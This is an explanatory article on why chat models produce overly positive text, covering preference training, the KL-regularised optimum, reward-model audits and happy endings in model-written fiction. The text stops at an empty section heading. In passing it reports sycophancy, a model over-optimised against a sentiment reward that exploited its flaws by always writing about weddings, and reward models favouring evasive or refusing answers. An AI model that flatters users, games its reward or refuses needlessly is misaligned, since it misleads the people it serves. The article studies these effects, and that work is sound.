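# Harmlessness training and positivity bias in language model outputs

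## Harmlessness training, valence and what a global positivity bias would be

Developers of chat assistants train a language model in two broad phases, first to predict text and then to answer people usefully while avoiding harm. People often complain that the resulting assistants are too positive, writing stories that end well, kind reviews and optimistic forecasts even when the request is harmless. They call this tendency positivity bias and usually blame it on harmlessness training.

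A typical case comes from *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023), a study in which writers worked on stories with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. One story was about four friends preparing an art exhibition. The model proposed a turning point at which one of them, Max, recovers his enthusiasm, the four come together despite their differences, and the exhibition becomes something they all cherish. The writer called this moralistic and optimistic and added, "I want a story that is cynical." The model also refused when the same writer asked for a sex scene in more detail. Safety training is meant to produce refusals like that, but the optimistic plot is harder to explain, since a story about a failed exhibition would not be dangerous. The study suggests that safety measures may get in the way of dark themes, but this is a guess, because it had no version of GPT-3.5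 without those measures for comparison.

### What each stage of training does

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Its parameters shift so that it gives each actual next word a higher probability. The resulting model, called a base model, continues a text in roughly the way it began.

Post-training covers everything after that. It usually starts with imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which people or other models write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to reproduce them, including their tone.

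The next stage is preference training, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the assistant to give high-scoring answers, while a KL penalty keeps its output probabilities close to those it started with. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the annotators' choices. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert explains that developers rely on comparisons because people can judge answers far more easily than they can write them. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only better than its rival and may still be poor. If annotators slightly prefer warm answers, that preference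 can affect the scores and, through them, the assistant's tone.

Harmlessness training is the part of post-training that rewards avoiding harmful content, and it is seldom a separate stage. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers did two separate jobs. In one, they asked a model for advice or help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful output and marked the more harmful answer. They were given no definition of harm and judged no other quality. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the merged data, about 73% of which is helpfulness data. They also read about 4,200 of the answers that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only about 12% were proper refusals or explanations of why a request was harmful. Another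 44% were harmless because the model had failed to give a sensible answer, and the remaining 44% were harmful but had been preferred only because the alternative was worse.

If the harmlessness data make outputs more positive, they do so as a side effect, since nobody in this procedure asked for cheerfulness. This may happen because annotators comparing two answers see the bleaker one as more harmful.

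Developers mix helpfulness and harmlessness data because neither works alone. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, a reward model trained on one kind did worse than chance on the other. That makes sense, because a score for helpfulness alone favours compliance with bad requests, while a score for harmlessness alone favours evasion. A finished assistant therefore carries the effects of both kinds of data, along with those of imitation. The same Anthropic paper reports that RLHF-trained models showed much more positive sentiment than plain language models in tests about race and religion. That gap alone doesn't show which data produced it, since people who pick the more helpful answer may well like a warm one.

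### Valence and its three baselines

Valence is how positive or negative a word, text, outcome or emotion is. High valence is not a fault in itself, since some texts, such as wedding toasts, should be cheerful. A claim of bias therefore needs a baseline. Researchers compare a model's output with what people write in the same situation, what the base model writes, or what actually happened. Real outcomes can settle a dispute about a forecast or a risk estimate but are little help in judging a short story.

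The choice matters more than it may seem, because one and the same output can be biased against one baseline and unremarkable against another. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing small sums would feel, from –50 to +50. Eight of nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Google's Gemini 3 Flash put large wins at the very top of the scale and large losses only about halfway down. People doing the same task rate the two about equally, so against the human baseline these models lean to the positive. But a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, did much the same: its fitted ratings for £5 were about +41 for a win and –32 for a loss. Against that baseline there may be no shift to explain. (No real outcome exists to check such a rating against.)

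Marks and Vollberg rightly treat the base-model result as preliminary, because it comes from an earlier run with slightly different prompts and none of the nine assistants was trained from that base model. The lean also depends on how the question is asked. When two of the assistants rated all the sums in a single prompt, it disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

The baseline also depends on which human text is used. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had successive versions of one open model, OLMo 32B, continue human stories, and counted the sentences that expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity. The fully trained version fell about 21 percentage points short of the human originals for stories from *The New Yorker*, but only about 6 points short for stories from StoryStar, a free self-publishing site. A critic who reads literary magazines and one who reads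 amateur fiction online could therefore reach different but accurate conclusions about the same model.

### Three claims in one complaint

The popular complaint conflates three claims, each of which can be true without the next: that outputs are more positive than they should be, that the shift is global, and that harmlessness training causes it.

Showing that a shift exists requires measuring a gap between the model's outputs and a named baseline on the same prompts. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) gives an early example from fiction, where GPT-4's stories ended happily more often than human ones. The paper offers RLHF only as one possible explanation for this gap.

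A global shift is a change of valence in the same direction across tasks that share no content. Happy endings alone cannot establish it, because they may have a cause specific to fiction, such as tidy stories among the answers the model learned to imitate. The evidence has to come from testing the same model versions on several unrelated tasks, and it should cover more than one model family. A task where the valence falls counts against the claim. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) compared eleven base models with their chat versions on a score meant to capture optimism in probability estimates. The chat version scored lower than its base in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, but higher in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family. Testing only Llama would therefore have wrongly suggested that post-training raises the score in general.

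Showing that harmlessness training is the cause requires an even stricter comparison, because a base model and its chat version differ in everything that post-training does. The comparison needs two assistants with the same pretraining and the same training procedure, only one of which has had the harmlessness data. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes models trained on helpfulness data alone and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, on the helpfulness part of a dataset and on the full set, but tested them for safety behaviour, including needless refusals, rather than tone. A test of the causal claim would run such pairs on ordinary requests and measure valence. If the helpfulness-only assistant were just as positive as the other, harmlessness training would not be the cause, however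 large the gap between both assistants and the base model.

### Faults that resemble positivity bias

Several other faults produce outputs that look too positive, and researchers who confuse them will misinterpret their results. Suppose a user shows an assistant a plan for a new restaurant. If half of comparable restaurants survive five years and the assistant gives this one an 80% chance for no particular reason, that is optimism bias, which is positivity bias in probability estimates. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) follows the psychological literature in defining it as overestimating favourable future outcomes and underestimating unfavourable ones. However, the paper's test compares the likelihood a model gives for an abstract person with the likelihood it gives for itself, and doesn't use real outcomes.

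Flattening is a narrower spread of emotion around neutral, so a story about the restaurant describes the opening night and the bankruptcy in the same even voice. Most of the change in Li and colleagues' *New Yorker* continuations was flattening. Sentences expressing conflict made up about 20% of the human text and 7.5% of the fully trained model's, but surprise and curiosity also fell, from about 21% to 13%, while neutral sentences rose from 29% to 45%. Sadness and warmth stayed comparatively stable after the imitation stage. Measuring only conflict would have made this look like a shift toward cheerfulness.

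Sycophancy depends on the user's view. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes it as affirming a belief that the user states or implies, even when this conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment, and notes that it often increases after preference training. A sycophantic assistant praises the restaurant plan because its owner is proud of it. Sycophancy can be distinguished from a positivity bias by presenting the same plan as one the user doubts. A sycophantic assistant will then criticize the plan, while one with a positivity bias will still judge it favorably.

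With overclaiming, the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to more than 100%, as when the assistant gives the restaurant a 60% chance of succeeding and, asked separately, a 55% chance of failing. This bears directly on the OptimismBench score. Cho and Koshiyama ask for both probabilities and compute

score = P(success) – (100 – P(failure)),

which is simply the sum of the two answers less 100. The restaurant answers score +15 and count as optimistic, though they hardly favour success over failure. Answers of 80% and 20% score zero, however rosy the 80% may be. Cho and Koshiyama do supply a remedy, which is to look at each answer's distance from 50 separately. Success above 50 with failure below it is optimism in the ordinary sense, and both above 50 is overclaiming.

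Finally, overconfidence can occur in both positive and negative judgments. An assistant that is 99% sure a restaurant will fail, when such predictions are right only four times in five, is both overconfident and pessimistic. A link between overconfidence and preference training has been reported since at least 2023, when *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cited OpenAI's finding that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) on question answering.

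### The skew already present in human language

All these comparisons are harder because the text that models learn from is not neutral. In 1969 the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, that human communication everywhere favours the positive. *Positivity of the English language* (Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues, 2011) found a clear positive bias in more than 10,000 of the most frequent English words. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 24 collections of text in ten languages, from books and news to song lyrics and Twitter. Native speakers rated about 100,000 common words from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest), with about 50 ratings per word. The median was above 5 in every collection, and rare words leaned positive about as much as common ones.

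Dodds and colleagues add that this does not make every text positive. By their measure, *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* both end negatively. In *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, Aithal and Tan (2021) found more positive than negative words even in negative reviews of restaurants, films and scientific papers, partly because people complain by negating positive words, as in "not great" or "not convincing". In those reviews, a sentiment classifier judged about 65% of the sentences containing a positive word to be negative. Counting positive words in a model's output can therefore misclassify a complaint as positive.

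Language models picked up some of this skew before preference training was common. In *RICA*, Zhou, Khanna and colleagues (2020) tested models that had not been trained for harmlessness, including BERT and GPT-2, on small inferences about invented things. For example, if a prindag is lighter than a fluberg, should it float more or less than a fluberg? Without further training, the models did no better than chance overall. They favoured words such as "more" and "easier" whatever the logic required, so they were right much more often when those words were correct than when the answer was "less" or "harder". Zhou and colleagues found that the positive words were about five times as frequent as the negative ones in Google's book data, and conjectured that the models followed frequency. Training on a balanced set reduced the bias in RoBERTa and GPT-2. The result may owe more to frequency than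 to valence, since "more" is not an especially happy word.

Base models are not cheerful in every setting. In the *New Yorker* continuations that Li and colleagues collected, the base version of OLMo expressed conflict in about 47% of its sentences, more than twice the human share, probably because emotionally charged genres are over-represented on the web. Halving that figure would make the model look more positive than its base but still leave more conflict in its fiction than in the human originals.

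## How training on a reward can shift the tone of outputs

If annotators prefer warm answers even slightly, the trained assistant can end up giving almost only warm answers, because preference training turns small differences in reward into much larger differences in probability.

### From reward to probability

Let x be a request and y one of the answers a model might give to it. The starting model gives that answer with probability π_ref(y|x), the trained model gives it with probability π(y|x), and the reward model gives it the score r(x,y). Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

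average reward under π – β × KL(π, π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, and the number β sets its strength. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on RLHF for text, give the form of the model that strikes the best balance:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, we can solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the quantity above gives β log Z – β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other model can do better. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

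Training therefore multiplies each of the old probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose a story can end only happily or sadly, and the starting model writes each ending half the time. If the happy ending scores 0.1 higher and β is 0.1, the odds of a happy ending rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and 73% of the stories end happily. If it scores 0.3 higher, the factor is e³, about 20, and 95% end happily.

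Developers usually fit a reward model so that the chance of an annotator picking one answer over another is 1/(1 + e^(–gap)). A gap of 0.1 therefore means that annotators choose the happy ending only 52.5% of the time, and a gap of 0.3 means about 57%. Training to the optimum raises the annotators' odds to the power 1/β, here the tenth power. Annotators who are close to indifferent would probably want a mixture of endings, but they can't ask for one because they judge each pair of answers in isolation.

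The values of β in the example are realistic. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 when they trained a model to summarize news articles and 0.03 for posts from Reddit, and Chehbouni and colleagues used 0.1 for their DPO models. With β at 0.03, a reward gap of 0.1 would produce 97% happy endings. Training runs can fall short of the optimum, though. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues could compute the best achievable reward, and their model was still well below it after two million training samples. Longer training closed most of the difference.

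Real answers are not simply happy or sad, so the general result concerns average valence. Let v(y) be the valence of an answer. Under the optimal model, the average is

E*[v] = E_ref[v × exp(r/β)] / E_ref[exp(r/β)]

where E_ref is an average over the starting model's answers. When r/β is small, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Substituting this and dropping the smaller terms leaves

E*[v] ≈ E_ref[v] + Cov(v, r)/β

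The covariance is positive if the starting model's more positive answers tend to get higher rewards, and negative if they tend to get lower ones. In the two-ending story, with a happy ending counted as 1 and a sad one as 0, the covariance is a quarter of the reward gap. For a gap of 0.1 the approximation gives 75% happy endings, close to the true 73%. For a gap of 0.3 it gives 125%, which is impossible, so the formula is reliable for the direction of a small shift and not for the size of a large one. (The exact rule is that as 1/β increases, average valence changes at a rate equal to the covariance under the model reached so far. The change slows down once nearly every story ends happily, because little variation remains.)

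This result can occur even if annotators don't like cheerfulness. If thorough answers also happen to be warmer than careless ones, a reward for thoroughness will raise warmth too. The formal analysis of sycophancy by Shapira and colleagues uses similar reasoning, applied to agreement instead of valence.

### When the shift would be global

The formula applies to one request at a time. Training makes the answers to a request more positive if the more positive answers to that request tend to score higher. That may well be true of bedtime stories and false of questions about a medicine's side effects, where an answer that leaves out the unpleasant ones is worse. If the covariance is positive for some kinds of request and negative for others, training will raise the valence of some outputs and lower that of others. A global shift requires a positive covariance for most kinds of request.

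The same formula also clarifies the dispute about causes. Suppose the reward is the sum of a score for helpfulness and a score for harmlessness. The covariance is then a sum as well:

Cov(v, r) = Cov(v, r_help) + Cov(v, r_harm)

Harmlessness training causes a positive shift only to the extent that the second term is positive. This is a simplification, because real reward models learn from mixed data and don't keep two separate scores, but it means a critic of harmlessness training has to show that the second term is positive.

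The formula treats every request as if the model could learn a separate set of probabilities for it, but a real network uses the same parameters for all requests. Training on one kind of request can therefore change the answers to other kinds, even if the reward was never applied to them. This matters especially for harmlessness data, which cover a narrow range of subjects. When Chehbouni and colleagues sorted Anthropic's data by topic, the helpful part was about things like cooking, history and holidays, while the harmless part was about things like digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. The only topic the two parts shared was the conversation between the crowdworker and the assistant itself. Harmlessness comparisons can affect a story about an art exhibition only if the reward model or the assistant carries over something it learned from conversations about crime and drugs.

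### Early experiments that rewarded positive sentiment

Tone was convenient to reward, so researchers showed early on that a reward can change a model's tone. Ziegler and colleagues further trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a collection of books and had it continue short excerpts from fiction. Hired labelers picked the best of four continuations at a time, with instructions to reward those that were "positive and happy". The rest of the procedure was standard RLHF with a KL penalty.

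After training on about 5,000 of these choices, the model produced continuations that labelers preferred to the original model's for 88% of the excerpts. A version trained on 20,000 choices did no better. The researchers agreed with the hired labelers on only 38% of the four-way sentiment choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A reward model can evidently learn a shared preference from very noisy judgments.

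In one published excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The original model continued with neutral dialogue, such as a request to speak to an officer. In all three samples from the trained model, the constable smiles at them. In the second he is "obviously pleased to see them", and in the third his eyes twinkle.

In the same paper, labelers rewarded a second model for "vividly descriptive" continuations instead of happy ones. The published samples from this model include a woman crouching in the moonlight with her body tense, another drawing a sword, and a third whose nose wrinkles in disapproval. These three samples show no drift towards happiness, though they are too few to prove much. The training procedure has no built-in direction, so any shift in tone has to come from the reward or the starting model.

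Anand and Getzen (2024), in *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, later repeated the idea without human labelers. They trained GPT-2 on film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the reward. On prompts held back from training, the mean sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

The best-known case is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2019 paper. He recalled that OpenAI had once accidentally over-optimized a model against a reward for positive sentiment, pushing it so far towards high scores that it exploited flaws in the reward. Whatever story it had to continue, the model ended up describing a wedding party. The plot usually got there by reasonable steps, but at least once the model broke off the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

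This behaviour follows from the formula, because as β shrinks towards zero, or as rewards grow large relative to it, the optimal model puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring kind of answer. The sentiment predictor was probably weak and rated weddings more confidently than other happy events, so the model wrote about weddings regardless of how a story began. The tests used only prompts from fiction, and no published experiment documents the case.

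All these experiments rewarded sentiment itself. When the reward is the valence, Cov(v, r) is the variance of v, which is never negative, so the shift is positive on every prompt where valence varies. The experiments show that reward training can make outputs more positive across a wide range of prompts, and that a few thousand noisy judgments are enough. They don't show that the rewards used for real assistants have the same effect, since nobody instructs annotators for those assistants to pick the happiest answer.

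The writer who published the wedding anecdote also mistakenly attributed the behaviour of another model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, to RLHF. That model gave strangely uniform answers. Asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, and asked whether bugs are real, it repeatedly replied that there is no one answer to this question. Many others made the same mistake at the time, and the writer later published a correction. OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, but had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, which is a form of imitation. When other researchers asked text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, for a random number, the fixation on 97 did not appear. Stereotyped output, including stereotyped cheerfulness, is therefore poor evidence that a reward produced it.

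### What real reward models score highly

Direct evidence has to come from reward models that developers built for general use. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten openly available ones that ranked high on a public leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to one question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, such as a word, a piece of a word or a fragment of code. The scores gave a complete ranking of the possible one-token answers, of which there were about 128,000 or 256,000, depending on the model family.

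The researchers related these rankings to valence using two lists of words that experts had rated for sentiment. Positive words scored higher than negative ones, as expected for this question. Less predictably, differences in sentiment affected the score more among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models, and in nine when the question was about the "best" thing ever. On requests like these, training would push a model from mildly positive words to very positive ones more strongly than from very negative words to mildly negative ones.

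The researchers also asked for the worst thing ever, and this time negative words scored higher than positive ones. On average, sentiment affected scores more among negative words than among positive ones, though only five of the ten models showed this.

The sign of the covariance changed with the question, so training on these rewards would make answers to the first question more positive and answers to the second more negative. This reversal rules out the simplest explanation of a global shift, in which reward models add a large bonus for positive words whatever the request. With such a bonus, "love" would score higher than "murder" even as an answer to the second question.

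A smaller bonus could still exist. If a word's score were its fitness as an answer plus a small amount for being positive, the effect of fitness would reverse between the two questions while the bonus stayed the same. Positive words would then gain slightly more under "greatest" than negative words gain under "worst". Comparing the two slopes within each model would reveal this if the questions are mirror images, but the paper's results suggest they are not. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including noncommittal answers such as "depends" and refusals such as "impossible". These models therefore seem to reward evasiveness, which is neither positive nor negative, regardless of the question.

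Christian and colleagues found that reward scores also varied with word frequency, which has nothing to do with fitness. Even after controlling for sentiment, common words tended to score higher than rare ones in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The researchers suspect that word frequencies learned in pretraining affect the reward. If positive words were more common than negative ones, this effect would favour them on every kind of request, even if no annotator preferred them. But the evidence that positive words are more common is mixed, since Dodds and colleagues found that rare words lean positive about as much as common ones.

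#### Words for harm and fragments of code

The study's lowest scores are its most relevant result for harmlessness training. Two of the reward models came from the same developer, one built on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Meta's Llama 3.2. For the "greatest thing" question, many of the Gemma model's lowest scores went to words for murder and rape, slurs, and profanities. The Llama model's lowest scores went mostly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse", with a few going to words for violence or for minority groups. Christian and colleagues interpret the Gemma results as a trace of a harmlessness objective and the Llama results as a trace of a helpfulness objective, since a stray code fragment is useless as an answer but hardly dangerous.

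That reading is plausible but unproven. The two models also have different base models, and the same study found that base models influence the rankings beyond what leaderboard position explains. The lists also don't show that words for harm are penalized in every context. "Murder" is a terrible answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a reward model trained purely for helpfulness should give it a low score too. The question about the worst thing is a better test because a word for harm is a fitting answer, and negative words did comparatively well on it.

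Both models gave very low scores to words for certain minority groups, including "homosexuals", which is stronger evidence that associations can spread. Most words would be odd answers to the question, but few scored this low. Christian and colleagues suspect that the words for these groups appear too often in the unsafe or rejected examples that reward models learn from. The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues fits this explanation, since it found "Muslim" and "Jewish" more often in the prompts of the harmless part of Anthropic's data than in those of the helpful part. If a reward model can learn to score down a group's name because of the conversations in which it appeared, it could in principle learn to score down illness, grief or failure in the same way, though nobody has shown that this happens.

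One-word answers are limited evidence because reward models learn from whole conversations, and a single token is an unusual input for them. The questions also ask for something good or something bad, so the correct answer largely determines the tone. In a story, by contrast, a sad ending and a happy one can be equally fitting, and a small bonus for the happy one would decide which scores higher. Christian and colleagues found similar biases in sequences of several tokens, but they constructed those sequences to get extreme scores, and ordinary replies look different. The ten models are also open ones from outside the major laboratories, whose own reward models might behave differently.

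### Tone in the preference data

A reward model learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, so any link between sentiment and preference should be visible in those pairs. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) measured sentiment in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain about 169,000 pairs. They found almost no connection between an answer's sentiment and whether it was chosen, with a correlation of about 0.017 (1 would be a perfect match). Joy was slightly more common among the chosen answers and anger among the rejected ones. Markers of politeness made no difference.

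This result may not show that the data has no lean towards the positive, because Oprea and Bâra seem to have scored whole conversations. The average lengths they report, about 956 characters for chosen texts and 940 for rejected ones, suggest this. Both texts in a pair are identical up to the final reply, so scoring the shared part would hide much of any difference between the replies.

The other problem is that even a correlation of 0.017 may not be negligible. Suppose that half of all answers are positive and half negative, independently within each pair. The correlation then implies that about 50.9% of chosen answers are positive, against 49.1% of rejected ones, and that annotators pick the positive answer in about 51.7% of the pairs where the two differ. By the formula above, with β at 0.1, the optimal model would give positive answers about 66% of the time instead of 50%. This calculation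 is idealized, since it assumes that the reward model learns exactly this preference and that training reaches its optimum. Still, it shows that a preference an audit of the data would barely detect could noticeably shift the outputs.

Reward models may also exaggerate patterns in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined a sample of 2,500 training pairs behind four reward models and found that certain surface features were more common in the answers people chose. It concludes that preference models often rely on such features more than the data justify. If positive tone worked the same way, the bias toward it would be stronger in the rewards than in the training pairs.

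Other datasets show a clearer difference in tone. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) found that conversations between simulated people were more positive than human ones, and looked for a cause in two collections of rated answers, PRISM and UltraFeedback. In both collections, answers rated above the middle of the scale were more positive on average than those rated below it, and the gap was larger in PRISM.

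This comparison does not measure the covariance in the formula, though, because Bian and colleagues pooled the answers to all prompts. If questions about holidays got cheerful answers and high ratings, while questions about war got grim answers and low ratings, the preferred answers would be more positive overall even if tone did not affect the ratings of answers to any one question. In that case, training would not change the tone. The collections also contain about 137,000 and 512,000 answers, so even a trivial gap would be statistically significant. The finding is compatible with a reward for positive tone but doesn't establish one, and it is not specific to harmlessness.

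Tone does not seem to be the main thing annotators respond to. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) used an automated method to find features that describe the answers in a dataset, then measured how well those features predict which answer people prefer. In Anthropic's data, the strongest positive predictors were educational content and a clear division into sections. In SHP, a set of preferences from Reddit, the strongest was an expression of surprise. Training on such preferences could still shift tone indirectly, since educational and well-organized answers may also be more upbeat than the alternatives.

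The most important audit for the dispute about harmlessness training would examine the two parts of Anthropic's data separately, but none appears to have been published. It is hard to predict which direction the result would go. In one pair that Oprea and Bâra reproduce, a user writes about drinking a lot of alcohol and feeling much better when drunk. The rejected reply begins, "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake." The chosen reply observes that the user seems to drink to cope with stress and suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead. Because the harmful answer is the more cheerful one, a reward model trained on many such pairs would learn to favor cautions. Comparisons in which the worse answer is a slur or a threat would teach it to favor positive replies, because almost any alternative is more positive. The many failed replies that Chehbouni and colleagues counted among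 the preferred harmless answers should have little effect on valence either way.

The reward models that Oprea and Bâra used include two of the same size, both built on GPT-2 large, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harmlessness. Oprea and Bâra compared how accurately the two models predict people's choices, but did not look at tone. A better test could use these existing models to score happy and sad endings to the same harmless stories. This would show which of them, if either, gives the happy ending the higher reward.

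## Fiction: happier endings and flatter emotional arcs

Fiction is a good place to look for positivity bias because a sad ending is rarely a mistake. If a model's stories nearly always end well and human stories often don't, accuracy cannot explain the difference. Researchers measure this difference by having readers classify plots or by computing a sentiment arc, which tracks how positive or negative a story is from beginning to end.

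### Computing a sentiment arc

Researchers score each sentence for valence and convert its place in the story to a number between 0 and 1, so that long and short stories line up. They then smooth the scores and average the curves of many stories. The table shows the first three steps for an invented story, with valence scores from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

| Sentence | Position | Reader's score | Smoothed | Word-list score | Smoothed |
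|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora opens a bakery with her savings. | 0.17 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| On the first morning, customers queue down the street. | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| In March the oven catches fire. | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| The insurer refuses to pay. | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| "Wonderful," says Nora. "Just what I needed." | 0.83 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
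| She hands the keys back to the landlord. | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

Each smoothed value is the mean of a sentence's score and those of its immediate neighbours. The story declines from 0.80 to 0.20 by the reader's scores. The word list's scores differ from the reader's only on the fifth sentence, where "wonderful" gets a high score despite Nora's sarcasm. That error raises the end of the smoothed curve to 0.60, so a story about a failed business looks like one about a recovery.

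Smoothing can distort the shape even when every score is right. The reader's raw scores rise on the opening morning before they fall, but the smoothed curve falls from the start. Smoothing can also turn random scores into gentle rises and falls that resemble a plot. Averaging can mislead in a similar way. If one story ends at 0.9 and another at 0.1, their mean curve ends at 0.5, which matches neither, so a flat average may hide very dramatic stories.

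Even an accurate emotional arc doesn't measure how dark a story is. A novel about a massacre may end with a survivor reaching safety, and its last page will score higher than the last page of a light comedy that ends with a missed train.

### GPT-4's missing tragedies

Tian, Huang and colleagues used both methods to compare human and GPT-4 plots in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024). They collected 819 synopses of recent English-language films from Wikipedia, leaving out well-known films that GPT-4 might have memorized, and reworded the titles and opening situations. GPT-4 then wrote a synopsis from each title, opening and genre.

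Annotators who had studied English or had experience analysing stories sorted 440 of the synopses into seven arcs, based on a scheme by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. Three annotators labelled each synopsis. Steady declines ("Riches to Rags") made up 14.6% of the human plots and 1.3% of GPT-4's. Plots that fall, rise and fall again ("Oedipus") made up 9.3% of the human plots and 1.7% of GPT-4's. Steady rises ("Rags to Riches") were more common in GPT-4's plots, at 13.0% compared with 4.4% of the human ones. The most common human arc, in which the hero gets into trouble and out again, accounted for more than half of GPT-4's plots.

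Tian and colleagues computed valence curves by having GPT-4 name three adjectives for the main character's feelings at each sentence, then looking up the adjectives in a dictionary of rated words. This avoids some problems with irony, since GPT-4 could describe Nora as bitter. But the curves also depend on how GPT-4 read the stories, and it had written half of them.

GPT-4's plots were more positive and less emotionally intense than the human ones, especially in the second half. They also reached the major setback and the climax earlier. Pacing may therefore explain part of the difference in positivity in the second half, because a story that solves its problem sooner has more sentences left for the happy aftermath. Pacing doesn't explain the shortage of tragic arcs, because the annotators identified each arc from the whole plot.

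The researchers tested no base model, so RLHF remains only a possible explanation for GPT-4's happier plots.

In another experiment, they asked GPT-4 for particular arcs, and it succeeded 54% of the time. They emphasize its trouble with negative plots such as Riches to Rags, where it succeeded only 33% of the time, but it did no better with Cinderella, in which a rise and a fall are followed by a happy ending. On average, it succeeded 55% of the time with the three arcs that end badly and 54% with the four that end well. GPT-4 could apparently write a downfall about as reliably as a triumph when asked, but it seldom wrote downfalls when no arc was requested.

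### Stories from newer models

Newer models still write tidier stories than people do. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 human short stories with versions by five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model wrote from a premise that another model had inferred from the human story. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words.

The conflict ended in understanding or acceptance in 47% of the models' stories and 27% of the human ones. The protagonist's own choices settled the plot in 69% of the models' stories and 46% of the human ones. The protagonist was morally ambivalent in 38% of the models' stories and 59% of the human ones.

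These endings are tidy but not always happy. A story may end, for example, with a widow accepting a death. Gemini's stories had the tidiest endings but also the bleakest settings, 88% of which were classed as bleak and oppressive. Events escalated least in Claude's stories, and GPT's stories left more reconciliations ambiguous than the other models' did.

Gemini 3 Flash classified the stories, though it agreed well with two human annotators on a sample of 12. The human collection also includes authors such as Poe and Dickens, so some of the contrast may reflect when the stories were written rather than whether a person or a machine wrote them.

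Evidence about positivity itself is more limited. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters had more positive relationships in models' science fiction than in human science fiction. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), people and a model took turns writing a story. The model's turns had an average valence of 0.004, which is neutral rather than cheerful, and the people's turns averaged –0.089. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

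Very short prompts produce the most uniformly reassuring stories. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The prompts specified only the nationality and a length of 1,500 words. In the typical American story, a woman tired of the big city returns to her home town, organizes a community event that revives it, and decides to stay. In one story for Ghana, the protagonist revives a village by organizing a festival and teaching everyone traditional dances. The Palestinian stories do involve conflict, but the characters respond by standing firm with their community, often beside an olive tree.

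Rettberg and Wigers based these conclusions mainly on word counts and close reading. They also ran a sentiment classifier, but it was trained on tweets and could not process a whole story, so they gave it 50-word summaries. The classifier could not detect emotional flattening because its six categories (joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise) did not include a neutral one.

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in stories about noncitizens. ChatGPT and Gemini favoured positive emotion and economic success and played down trauma and irregular migration status.

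### Before and after post-training

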